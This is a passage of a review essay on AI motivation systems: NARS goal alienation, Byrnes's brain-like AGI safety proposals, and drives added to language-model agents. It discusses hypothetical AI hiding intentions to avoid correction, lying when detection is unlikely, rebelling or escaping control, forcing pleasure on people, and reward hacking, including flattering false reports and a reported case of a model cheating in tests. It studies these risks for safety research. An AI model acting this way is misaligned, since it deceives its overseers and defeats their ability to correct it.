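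This argument is about types of design, and the size of each risk remains unknown. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) began developing tests for a related problem, that a language model would disable the mechanisms that keep it aligned if it could. They name unstable preferences as one of two risk factors. At the time, they did not think the problem was obviously present in existing models.

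### Goals that outlive their purpose

Goals can also drift in an agent that does not learn from reward. The AI researcher Pei Wang designed NARS, a system that reasons with too little knowledge and too few resources to be sure of its conclusions. His paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) describes how such a system can handle many changing goals, and his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains the idea at more length.

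People give NARS its *original* goals, and it produces *derived* goals from these and its beliefs. If a household robot has the goal of keeping its owner's father comfortable, and believes that a warm house makes him comfortable, it derives the goal of a warm house. NARS first raises the *desire-value* of a warm house, which combines the effects of all the goals it has considered. A goal of saving fuel would lower this value. A state becomes a goal that NARS pursues only if its desire-value is high enough.

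From then on, NARS treats the derived goal independently of its source. If the father moves out, the robot may keep heating the house. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this *functional autonomy* in people. Wang calls the wider process *goal alienation*, in which a derived goal may even obstruct the goal it once served. A Soar agent avoids this problem because its subgoals disappear once they have served their purpose.

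Wang gives two reasons for letting derived goals survive. A system with limited resources cannot remember where every goal came from, and an old goal may become useful again, for example when the father visits. He also credits alienation with much that people admire, such as art, music and science pursued for their own sake. In his view, a system that adopted only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer, so alienation cannot be banned without giving up intelligence.

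This conclusion is too strong. His argument shows that an agent can't keep a complete record of its goals, but the agent could still keep a partial one. The robot could store the reasons for its twenty most influential goals and check each night whether those reasons still held. It would then turn the heating down the day after the father left, even if it never found out why it had started to alphabetise the spices.

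If Wang is right about derived goals, choosing good original goals is not enough to make a machine safe, because its experience matters just as much. He therefore rejects Yudkowsky's hope for an AI whose goals can be known to stay stable through many self-modifications. He agrees with Omohundro that most systems will want to protect themselves and acquire resources, but points out that people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs. His solution is to let such goals form but keep them from becoming dominant.

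That would need a way of controlling which goals dominate, and in Wang's account, many events in the system's life together determine which ones do. A designer could cap the influence of a goal she had foreseen, such as acquiring money, but would find it harder to cap one that the system derived for itself. In a forum discussion, *Pei Wang: Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, one reader asked whether Wang considered inconsistent goals unavoidable or desirable. Wang's answer seems to be some of each, since he treats the inconsistency as a consequence of limited resources and welcomes some of its results.

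### A co-author's later doubts

In 2018, Herd and three colleagues wrote that most humans are arguably benevolent enough that they would probably make other people's lives much better if they had nearly unlimited power. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, posted around the start of May 2025, one of the four, almost certainly Herd, writes that he still endorses much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". He says he only half endorsed those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors.

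When a reader compared training an AI to raising a child, he replied that the 2017 paper had taken a similar approach, but "I no longer think this framing is adequate to align AGI". His first reason is that a human-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer, as Steven Byrnes's long attempt illustrates. He believes that people have sophisticated innate mechanisms that create and preserve kindness towards others. He says these mechanisms are weaker or absent in the 5–10% of people considered sociopathic or psychopathic, and in every AI system built or conceived so far. Good training alone is therefore unlikely to make an AI care about people.

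His second reason would apply even if developers copied the instincts perfectly. People behave well partly because of the society around them, and an AGI would not be in the same position. Even people living in society have committed genocide and practised slavery, which he attributes to a mixture of psychopathy, false beliefs and self-interest. He says many ordinary people go along because they fear for their families or want to avoid conflict with their peers.

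He still compares AI with people. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* recommends the comparison because people are also goal-directed, deceptive, unpredictable and sometimes dangerous. In 2017 he treated the likeness to people partly as a reason to expect friendly machines, but by 2025 he was using it mainly to explain why capable machines would be dangerous.

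## Brain-like AGI and the design of its reward function

Herd cites Steven Byrnes's attempt to reverse-engineer human social instincts. Byrnes is a safety researcher at Astera, which is also trying to build brain-like AI. He uses *brain-like AGI* to mean a machine that learns and plans by the same methods as the human brain, whether its developers copied those methods or reinvented them. The programmers would have to write its reward function, and Byrnes wants to find one that would make the machine care about people. He first published his theory as an online series in 2022, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes his latest revision. No brain-like AGI exists, so he bases his claims about its safety on neuroscience and the behaviour of simpler learning machines.

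### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they *learn from scratch*, meaning that their outputs are useless early in life and become useful only with experience. The parts that learn from scratch form the *Learning Subsystem*, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. The other parts, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, form the *Steering Subsystem*, whose circuits the genome specifies in advance. One of these circuits gives a cold person goosebumps, and another makes food more rewarding when the body is short of it.

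The Steering Subsystem supplies the reward signal, so it strongly influences what the Learning Subsystem learns to do. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel and a person have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and the person gets one for gaining status.

The Steering Subsystem relies on simple senses of its own and has no concept of debt or soy sauce. When a dark shape expands above a mouse, a circuit in the brainstem makes the mouse run, because such a shape is often a bird. The genome could not attach this reaction to the visual cortex, since it cannot specify in advance which neurons there will come to represent birds. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in each subsystem.

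Motives raise the same difficulty, because a circuit that registers sweetness cannot recognise a plan to visit a bakery. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors, which he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each one takes the thought currently active in the Learning Subsystem and predicts a signal the Steering Subsystem can use, such as a sweet taste or a pain in the arm. When the real signal arrives, the predictor adjusts to predict better next time.

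### From a bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes uses the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. When a six-year-old girl tastes it for the first time, the sugar on her tongue triggers a reward, and her Thought Assessors learn to connect the thought of eating this cake with sweetness and reward. Byrnes calls this *credit assignment*.

Twenty years later, she passes a bakery and thinks of going in for a slice. The predictors respond to this thought before she tastes anything, and the Steering Subsystem judges the plan by their predictions. In a simple version, the plan's value is the predicted sweetness multiplied by her hunger. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the plan's value is 0.72, which beats walking on if that has a value of 0.3. After a large lunch, her hunger might be 0.1 and the plan's value 0.08, so she keeps walking. She had to learn what a bakery is, but the drive that makes the plan attractive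 is innate.

Steps toward a reward can also become attractive. Byrnes found himself taking out his phone without knowing why, because he had so often done it just before checking Twitter. Herd and colleagues describe this spread of value by association. Byrnes sees no deep division in the brain between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means.

As a first approximation, credit for a reward goes to whatever thought is active at the time, so mistakes are easy. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once mistook the onset of flu for love when she felt a flutter in her stomach on a date. An AGI rewarded whenever its owner was pleased with an honest answer could make a similar mistake. It could come to value honesty or merely the owner's pleased expression, since it would be thinking about both.

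### Whether the cortex starts out blank

Byrnes cites comparisons between species as part of his evidence for learning from scratch. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He also points to fruit flies, in which smell signals go both to a structure that seems to learn from scratch and to one that produces innate responses.

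*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists supporters and opponents of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. O'Reilly accepts this idea, but evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it, because they believe the mind has innate modules for particular kinds of problem. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. In their view, the cortex can do useful things from the start and improves with experience.

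The figures on brain size do not show whether the cortex has innate modules, because a cortex full of them could be just as large. The mouse argument is stronger but partly circular, because it assumes that the cortex has to learn to detect birds. If so, the genome cannot attach a reaction to a bird detector in the cortex, but it might be able to if evolution had put a detector there.

The dispute matters for safety. If babies are born with a concept of other people's feelings, the genome could attach sympathy directly to that concept. In that case, an AGI built with human reward circuits but no innate concepts in its cortex would lack the concept that sympathy attaches to.

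### What programmers would put in by default

Byrnes expects developers to include the drives that an AGI needs to become intelligent. Curiosity is probably one, at least early in training. Another may be an innate interest in human speech or activity, because a machine with only curiosity might study the shapes of clouds indefinitely.

Byrnes doubts that intelligence requires human social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths can plan, do science and answer quiz questions about justice without caring about it. This counts against Jilk and colleagues' suggestion that social drives may be essential for cognitive development. The example is not decisive, though, because Byrnes thinks sociopaths still have some social instincts and find people more interesting to manipulate than toys.

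Programmers can reward anything they can measure. Someone who wanted an AI to make money would probably reward increases in a bank balance. This would work until the AI became clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. When today's reinforcement learners misbehave, researchers switch them off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. Avoiding correction is one of the instrumental subgoals that Omohundro describes.

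Jeff Hawkins, who has a similar two-part theory of the brain, is less worried because he thinks the cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. An AGI would also have a Steering Subsystem, and its safety would depend largely on what that subsystem contained.

A commenter on *Value loading in the human brain*, an older version of one of Byrnes's posts, would leave out homeostatic drives too. A powerful robot would then recharge only because it needed power to do what its supervisor wanted. The robot would have fewer motives that could conflict with the supervisor's wishes, but without a homeostatic target to limit how much power it seeks, it may seek as much as it can find a use for.

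### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two routes to safe AGI. The designers of a *controlled AGI* decide what it should want, for example to invent a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and try to give it exactly that motive. The designers of a *social-instinct AGI* give it an edited version of human social drives and let its goals develop from them. These designers can't list its goals in advance, but they know something about the process that produces them. Byrnes recommends research on both routes and thinks designers could combine them.

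Controlled AGI has no working example in nature, and nobody knows how to write a reward function for "do what my supervisor wants". The machine's goals would consist of concepts it had learned itself, which might not match its designers' concepts. Control is also likely to slow the machine down, for example by making it wait for human approval, so competing companies would be tempted to loosen it. In his latest work, Byrnes is much more pessimistic about this route than about the other.

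Humans are a partial precedent for social-instinct AGI, but nobody has worked out the circuits behind human social instincts. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. The circuitry they don't understand could include whatever keeps an otherwise kind person from doing something terrible.

Even if designers copied the circuits perfectly, they could not assume that the machine would behave like a person. It would probably have no human body or ordinary childhood, and it might simulate ten times as many neurons as a human brain has. The designers would need to understand how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes says no one has yet written the textbook on this. Competition is also a problem, because a ruthless version of the machine might earn more than a generous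 one.

A loving upbringing cannot replace human social instincts. Some wolves and chimpanzees raised as family members later attacked the people who raised them. Byrnes adds that a brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left home, so its habits would eventually depend more on its drives and on the world than on its childhood. Early experience could still matter if the AGI soon did something irreversible or rewrote its own code to preserve its first values. Jilk and colleagues propose installing human social instincts in an AGI and then raising it in a human family, and Byrnes thinks the upbringing part of this plan would probably work.

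### Why reading the machine's mind would not be enough

A programmer could try to check an AGI's motives by reading its learned model of the world. This model would consist of an enormous number of unlabelled entries, unlike the symbols of a Soar agent. Byrnes supports research on reading such models but gives four reasons, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, not to depend on it:

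- Some entries may resist explanation, like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charming.
- There may be millions of them. At a minute each, a million entries would take one person more than eight working years.
- The AGI would keep learning, so its concepts and desires could change after somebody had checked them.
- A company that kept pausing its AGI to check it could lose to a rival that did not.

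Instead of reading everything, an overseer might be able to monitor a few important concepts, such as the AGI's idea of its owner, and check them again whenever they changed. Byrnes has suggested recording how each concept acquired its value, which might help people trace a strange desire back to the drive that produced it. These methods would ease the problem of scale, but they depend on knowing which concepts to watch, and a dangerous plan could use one that nobody had thought to monitor.

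### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers which social instincts to copy. The two he finds most useful come from a brain circuit he proposed in 2024, and both are hypotheses about how human kindness works.

*Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. By itself, it would give an AGI the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes expects a superintelligence with that goal to strap people to tables and keep them on heroin, or to replace them with something that feels pleasure more efficiently. It would do this out of real concern for how people feel, whereas Loosemore's nanny reached much the same plan from a badly written definition of happiness.

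*Approval Reward* uses the same circuit when the friend is thinking about oneself. Suppose a boy helps his sister with her homework and sees that she is pleased with him, which triggers a reward. His predictors learn to connect this reward with being helpful. Later, he only has to imagine her reaction to feel good, and eventually he takes pride in being helpful even when he is alone. People can come to take pride in honesty and following social norms in the same way.

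An AGI with both drives would want people to be happy, but it would also want to be the kind of machine that respects their wishes. It might therefore decide not to give people heroin, even if it could predict exactly how much they would enjoy it.

With enemies, both rewards change sign, so people enjoy seeing them suffer and enjoy provoking them. Byrnes would leave this reversal out by making the AGI treat everybody as a friend. It could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But he suspects that people understand one another's feelings by briefly simulating them, so an AGI that could never feel spite might have trouble recognising it in others.

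To build the two drives, programmers would need to find and label the AGI's concepts of human emotions, and make sure it used them when it thought about people. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI form these concepts by watching videos of people, and then having programmers search its model for them. He considers this kind of inspection inadequate as a general safeguard, but here the programmers would know what to look for. The AGI would also need to talk with real people to learn how they felt about it.

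### Who counts as a person

Sympathy helps only those whom the AGI regards as having feelings. If it saw people the way most people see bacteria, it would be indifferent to them. If it extended its sympathy to teddy bears, it might spend resources on their comfort that could have gone to people. Byrnes believes that humans have innate detectors for faces, voices and soft touch, which respond reliably to family members but still allow people to disagree about whether flies have feelings.

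He is optimistic about the detectors because ordinary machine learning can already recognise human speech and faces, and programmers could tune the detectors to respond only to people. He would leave out animals and expects the AGI to treat them well to the extent that people want it to. Animals' welfare would then depend on human concern, which has not reliably protected them so far.

The harder problem is that sympathy gives an agent a reason to ignore suffering. If the household robot's owner is in pain that the robot cannot relieve, Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant for the robot to think about her. The robot could avoid this penalty by coming to treat her groans as just noise. Byrnes describes people shutting out another person's suffering in a similar way. A good face detector would not prevent this, because the robot could still recognise her face while ignoring what she felt.

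### Being good when nobody could catch it

Byrnes presents his other two worries as arguments between an imagined optimist and pessimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest because they might get caught lying. Suppose an agent would gain 1 point from a lie but lose 100 points from the shame of exposure. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 5 points, so the agent tells the truth. A superintelligence might reduce that chance to one in a thousand. The expected loss would then be 0.1 points, so it would lie.

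The optimist replies that pride works differently. A person can care how she would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom she can manipulate. Byrnes also examines his own honesty. He dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind, but he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he mainly wants to be honest and correct.

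If the agent loses 3 points of pride whenever it lies, whether or not anyone finds out, it will refuse a lie that gains it 1 point but still tell one that gains it 10. Pride can therefore remove the need for detection, but an AGI with much more to gain from lying than any person would need correspondingly more pride.

The pessimist adds, much as Herd does, that people seem to need occasional contact with others who can hold them to account. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was not absolute. The optimist's better suggestion is to find out why people need this contact and whether programmers can remove the need from an AGI. Byrnes believes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers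 set up the AGI's motives correctly.

### Reaching bliss by small steps

The last worry is that the desire for pleasure will gradually override the virtues. An AGI that respected social norms would not force heroin on anybody today. But it could keep nudging those norms until people accepted something equivalent, without breaking one at any step.

The optimist argues that this assumes the AGI's virtues are short-sighted. An AGI that was proud of respecting people would notice that it was steering their culture, disapprove and stop. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The optimist also argues that a very strong Sympathy Reward would lead to forced bliss and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should help people without overriding everything else. The pessimist grants this but says the argument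 is not conclusive.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the AGI chooses the plan with the highest value of

*w* × sympathy + approval

where *w* is the strength of Sympathy Reward, and its three plans score as follows:

| Plan | Sympathy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary help | 6 | 5 |
| Forced bliss | 100 | −50 |

The AGI chooses ordinary help when *w* is between about 0.17 and 0.59. If a new drug raises the sympathy score for forced bliss to 1,000, the AGI leaves people alone when *w* is below 0.056 and forces bliss on them when it is higher, so no value of *w* leads it to choose ordinary help. A setting that was safe in testing can therefore fail when better technology makes more pleasure possible. A designer could limit how much sympathy any plan can earn, as a homeostatic need limits the value of more charge, but would then have to choose the limit.

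Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but could still lead to failure in practice. He admits that he doesn't know the right balance.

### The value drift dilemma

A designer also has to decide how much the AGI's values may change. If she locks in values such as the belief that torture is bad, she prevents moral progress, and the AGI may break when its concepts change. If she locks in none, she cannot predict what the AGI will want after new technology and ideas have transformed its picture of the world. Byrnes calls this the *value drift dilemma*, which restates the choice Herd and colleagues describe between motivation drift and representation drift.

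A related dilemma is whether the AGI should keep learning from the signals that teach it what is good. Suppose a detector signals to the household robot when its owner is pleased. If the robot keeps learning from the detector, new technology may eventually produce convincing images of pleased owners, and the robot will learn to like those. If it stops learning from the detector after a year, representation drift may change the meaning of what it learned.

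Byrnes used to reject each plan because of one side of these dilemmas, then reject its replacement because of the other. He now points out that human societies face the same choices even without AGI. If he had to choose, he would mostly let values keep changing, as people's do, and trust the AGI to use foresight to protect the ones it cares about.

This would suit an AGI that already had good values, but, as with Goertzel's self-repairing goals, one with bad values would protect those too.

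### An AGI that tells people what it has worked out

Byrnes's current proposal assumes that a company has built a brain-like AGI with no concern for people, that several rivals are at most a year or two behind, and that attempts to stop the technology have failed. Whatever he recommends must be possible to program and acceptable to the people who would use it, and it must, within months, help protect the world from someone else's dangerous superintelligence.

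He would build an AGI that wants to understand this situation and explain the options to people. It would have read-only access to books and websites, and people would decide what to do. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", because it should keep arguing its point when its users are wrong. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

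An AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. One that wanted to be helpful might be too polite to contradict them. An AGI that tried to solve the problem by itself would probably escape human control, so the future would depend entirely on its values. Byrnes also considers giving the AGI a single engineering problem, but he can't think of one whose solution would provide enough protection.

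The proposal depends on making the AGI proud of honesty in particular. Byrnes describes two ways a man named Bob could become proud of his knowledge of wine. In the *person-first* pathway, people he admires love wine, and he wants them to think well of him. In the *desire-first* pathway, Bob loves wine to begin with. He therefore admires other people who know about it, imagines their approval, and becomes proud of his own knowledge.

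Byrnes distrusts the person-first pathway for honesty because seeming honest earns as much approval as being honest and is probably easier to learn. He would instead give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion. It should then admire people who explain things clearly and become proud of doing the same. He thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way himself.

This is the least certain part of the plan. Byrnes says he is still hazy about the mechanism, and his evidence for it comes largely from introspection. An AGI that hates confusion has a good reason to learn the truth but not necessarily to share it, and many people enjoy knowing things that others don't. Byrnes next hopes to study how innate drives produce different adult personalities, which might reveal how often a dislike of confusion leads to honesty.

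The AGI could also be right but fail to convince anyone. A record of accurate forecasts would help, as would great skill at persuasion, though that skill would also make a dishonest AGI more dangerous. The AGI must also care about the future enough to work on the problem, but not so much that it takes over to solve it. Byrnes thinks this balance is possible because some people seem to manage it.

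One reader proposed making AIs risk-averse instead, citing a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world. Byrnes answers that giving honest advice can also be a gamble. Suppose the AI values ruling the world at 1, being paid and safe at 0.99, and destruction by a rival superintelligence at 0. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5. Honest advice that people have a 40% chance of following is worth about 0.4, so even this very risk-averse AI would rebel. The reader suggested that people could let the AI act on its own advice, but Byrnes objects that an AI free to act would no longer need their payment.

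### Whether every motive comes from reward

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that all human motives, including the desire for justice, come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. One reason is that if programmers set the reward to zero in MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, it will act at random forever and never develop a desire for justice. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and others that control parenting. Finally, he accepts Hume's law, that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts alone, so a cortex that only predicts the world could not produce values.

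The philosopher Aaron Sloman distinguishes *reward-based* motivation from *architecture-based* motivation. An agent with reward-based motivation pursues something because of a reward it has received or expects. In an agent with architecture-based motivation, a built-in mechanism creates a goal whenever certain conditions arise, much as a reflex produces a movement. Evolution may have favoured such mechanisms because the goals they created were useful, but the agent need not expect or receive any reward.

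For example, a designer could program the household robot with a rule that gives it the goal of picking up any unfamiliar object. The robot would form this goal the first time it saw a corkscrew, before it had learned anything about the consequences of doing so. A Soar programmer could write such a rule, so architecture-based motivation is possible in a machine.

This weakens Byrnes's argument from MuZero, which shows what happens when one kind of program lacks a reward, but not that every brain works like that program. Hume's law is no obstacle either, since the built-in rule supplies the value. The rodent experiments show that innate circuits control social behaviour, but a circuit could do this by creating a goal directly instead of sending a reward.

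Byrnes's Thought Assessors are a good answer to the question of how innate rules could produce abstract motives. An innate rule can respond to a face or a loud noise, but it cannot respond to injustice unless something connects it to that learned concept, as Thought Assessors do. A more general innate rule could avoid this problem. If it made a child want to do whatever the adults around her often did, she could acquire complicated goals without a separate reward for each.

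Adults may therefore have both kinds of motive. This would complicate Byrnes's plan, because he considers the choice of reward function by far the most important way to influence a brain-like AGI. If its developers also copied mechanisms that create goals directly, the AGI could have goals that nobody would find by reading the reward function.

### How different language models are

Today's language models often follow instructions sensibly. If a user asks one to fix the memory leaks in a program, it will usually not delete the whole program, although that would technically remove the leaks. Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AGI to inherit this behaviour. He believes language models get most of their abilities from *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to predict what a person would write and then writes it. People, by contrast, copy what they see others do only if they want to. Byrnes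 also thinks imitation limits how far language models can go beyond what people already know, so developers of brain-like AGI could not use it to make their machines safe.

Byrnes once wrote that popular AI systems mostly lacked the brain's ability to form thoughts that combine immediate actions with flexible long-term plans. A reader asked whether a language model that writes out its plans before acting might have this ability. Byrnes deleted the passage, although he still believed that something like his original claim was true.

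Developers also train language models by reinforcement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests looks like the behaviour Byrnes expects from a reinforcement learner. The difference between language models and brain-like AGI therefore looks more like one of degree. This offers little reassurance about brain-like AGI, because language models would be becoming more like the kind of machine he fears.

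People may also be more like language models than Byrnes supposes. In Byrnes's cake example, a hungry person uses a learned model of the world to work out that ordering a slice will bring a sweet taste. *Social agency* (2026) suggests instead that the person has learned from other people to associate hunger with ordering food. If most human plans are like this, people, like language models, get much of their competence from imitation.

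How someone responds to a closed bakery would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who had only learned to order cake when hungry might give up, while someone with a good model of the world might think of ringing the baker's sister. People sometimes improvise like this, which favours Byrnes, but they may do it by combining things they have seen others do. A language model can also combine what it has learned in new ways, so improvising would not by itself show that a person plans differently from a language model.

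## Motivational systems added to language models

Byrnes worries about the reward function of a brain-like machine because it would keep shaping the machine's motives as long as the machine kept learning. Most AI agents in 2026 have a language model at their core and no separate motivational system. Their goals depend on how developers trained the model and on the text it receives. Several researchers have tried to add needs, drives or urges like those in Psi and CLARION to these agents.

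### Where a language model agent gets its goals

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes a typical agent as a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's prompt, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. It predicts the text likely to come next, usually reasoning followed by an action written as code. The program runs the code and includes the result in the next prompt. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without code.

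Suppose a household robot works this way and its owner types "clean the kitchen". The robot's goal is then a line of text, which she can change by typing another. But developers usually also fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, for example to give answers that people rate highly, and this can leave it with tendencies that aren't written in any prompt. Because people tend to rate good news highly, the robot might report that a sticky floor is spotless.

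A *harness*, the ordinary software around a language model, supplies objectives, checks the model's work and determines when to retry or stop. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts from the observation that people still write most of this control logic. Some harnesses can rewrite their own prompts or code, but an external score determines which changes they keep.

A component called "motivation" may do little more than manage goals. Hu and Ying (2025) consider human-like motivation too complex to build, so *Unified Mind Model* replaces it with one module that sets goals and another that monitors progress. Users of their agent-building software describe an agent's motivation in free text. The design lets an agent adjust its goals during a task but gives it no needs that could produce new ones.

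### Needs and feelings in a simulated town

*Generative Agents* (2023) presents 25 agents in a small town like the one in the computer game The Sims. They wake up, cook breakfast and go to work. Each agent keeps a record of its experiences in ordinary language. A language model condenses this record into more general *reflections* and uses it to plan what the agent does next. An agent's motives are therefore part of the text about its life. It may cook breakfast because such a person would do so in the morning, without any variable for hunger. The evaluation tested whether the agents behaved believably and found that they did.

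*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) gives simulated agents basic needs such as hunger, health and energy, along with emotions and relationships of varying closeness. These change as the simulation runs, and the agents use them to adapt their daily activities and conversations. A dashboard shows each agent's status over time, so an observer could check whether an agent was hungry before it went to lunch. Experiments in the paper support the claim that the agents adapt in this way.

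*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) compares versions of an agent, PSYA, with different psychological modules. Three people rated the agents' behaviour in a simulated town on a scale from 0 to 5. Adding an emotion module raised the average score for natural emotions from 3.65 to 4.36, and a module for the agent's sense of self raised consistency of character from 3.46 to 4.83. A module for wandering thoughts raised the diversity of behaviour from 2.73 to 3.93. After failing a job interview, an agent without this last module would typically take a walk or talk to a friend, while an agent with it might remember a book about animal protection and visit an animal shelter.

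Each module mainly improved the quality it targeted, which suggests that the modules have an effect. But the ratings measure how human the agents seemed, and an agent can seem convincingly sad without sadness determining what it does. The unmodified agent was also already quite believable, with a credibility rating of 4.21 that rose only to 4.57 with all the modules.

### A motive for speaking

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, apply motivation to the narrower problem of when an AI should speak in a group chat. Many earlier systems tried to predict the next speaker from the conversation. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on chat logs in which anyone could reply to 95% of the messages. The language model GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly about 70% of the time when a message addressed a particular person, but only 12% of the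 time when anyone could reply, which is roughly the same as guessing.

They conclude that the decision to speak depends on inner motives that are not visible in the conversation. The same result would also occur if several people were ready to reply and the fastest typist replied first. Either way, the transcript alone is a poor guide to when an AI should speak.

To find out what moves people to speak, Liu and colleagues had 24 people take part in group chats and explain their decisions. From these explanations they drew ten themes, including whether a thought is relevant and whether it fills a gap in information. Their agent uses such criteria in five stages:

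1. An event in the conversation triggers the process.
2. The agent retrieves relevant memories.
3. It forms thoughts that it could express.
4. It rates its motivation to express each thought.
5. It decides whether to speak.

The motivational state is the rating attached to a thought at a particular moment. It changes as the agent evaluates new thoughts, and it determines whether the agent speaks. A need in Psi is more persistent, since a Psi agent's need for company can grow while nothing is happening.

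In user studies, people preferred this agent more than 82% of the time over one that predicted the next speaker and had a fixed persona. It also did better on all seven measures, including coherence and the timing of its contributions. This shows that the whole system works well in conversation, but the advantage may come partly from thinking before each message. Comparing it with a version that generated the same thoughts but chose among them at random would show how much the motivation rating contributed.

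### CLARION's drives around a language model

In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) proposes a more thorough combination of language models with the CLARION cognitive architecture. He argues that language models capture something like human intuition and instinct, which CLARION assigns to its implicit bottom level. He considers five roles for the models, from handling only perception to handling all implicit processes, and prefers the last because it is the most general. CLARION's explicit top level would prompt the models, check their answers and overrule them when necessary.

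The motivational state would consist of CLARION's drives, which would change and produce a goal as they do in the original architecture. That goal would shape what the agent asks a language model to do. In the earlier kitchen example, CLARION would choose to ask the owner for help, and the language model could word the request. Drives would also affect which memories the model receives, because the agent would retrieve past episodes partly by how well they had satisfied its drives.

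Sun expects human-like drives to make language models more autonomous, more consistent and better aligned with human values, but reports no experiment with the combined system. He describes asking a language model how to plant four trees equally far apart in three-dimensional space. It failed at first, but when he added that the solution was simple and asked for fewer than 30 words, it correctly placed the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron. He takes this as an example of how explicit processes can guide a language model. However, it is a single example in which a person supplied the hint, and it involved no drives.

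Making language models the source of instinct could also undermine Sun's hopes for alignment. A designer might set the drive for dominance to zero, but the model would still have learned from text how domineering people behave. The robot could choose the harmless goal of asking for help and then bully its owner into helping. The designer would have to control the motives implicit in the model as well as the drives in the system around it.

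### Artificial Id and the experiment behind it

Shkolnikov proposes replacing part of the harness with an *artificial id*, an internal drive that determines whether an agent should continue, stop or change course. A language model would serve as the *ego* and work out how to carry out whatever the id favoured. He uses these psychoanalytic terms only for this division of labour.

His experiment simulates a body moving in a virtual Petri dish and contains no language model. A built-in command pushes the body weakly towards the estimated location of food, and a controller, which is a program with only 20 adjustable numbers, adds its own push. Each controller has a limited lifetime, measured by a clock that runs twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's time runs out, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body.

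No signal directs a controller toward food, but a controller that stays near food lasts longer and is likely to leave more copies. Its clock runs at one-twentieth of the normal rate near food, so a controller that spends 74% of its time there averages 0.26 + 0.74/20 = 0.297 of the normal rate and lasts about 3.4 times as long as one that never goes near food. The drive is stored in the controllers' parameters, changes as altered copies replace old controllers, and affects action through the force the controllers apply to the body.

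Shkolnikov ran the experiment three times in each of three worlds:

- *An accurate estimate.* The built-in command brought the body close to the food. The controllers that survived best added a nearly constant backward push, which stopped the body from turning and kept it just inside the food region. They didn't need their sensors for this, although a hand-built controller that used sensors did better.
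- *An outdated estimate.* The controllers came to steer by a local food signal. The share of time near food rose from 3% to 68%, 74% and 86% in the three runs. The best constant push achieved 41%.
- *Reversed sensors.* Halfway through, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food signal. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that could still change recovered to more than 41% in all three runs.

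He also moved the food to a different source. Populations that could adapt then spent 80%, 54% and 72% of their time near it, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for those that could not.

The experiment shows that a very simple controller can acquire useful behaviour, and later replace it, without a description of the task. But Shkolnikov chose the rule that food prolongs a controller's life, and he acknowledges that this gives the population a fitness criterion. The designer therefore still determines what counts as success, as with a reward function. Three runs per world are also too few to estimate the method's reliability. The adaptation came from replacing controllers, so it provides little evidence about how a single agent might learn.

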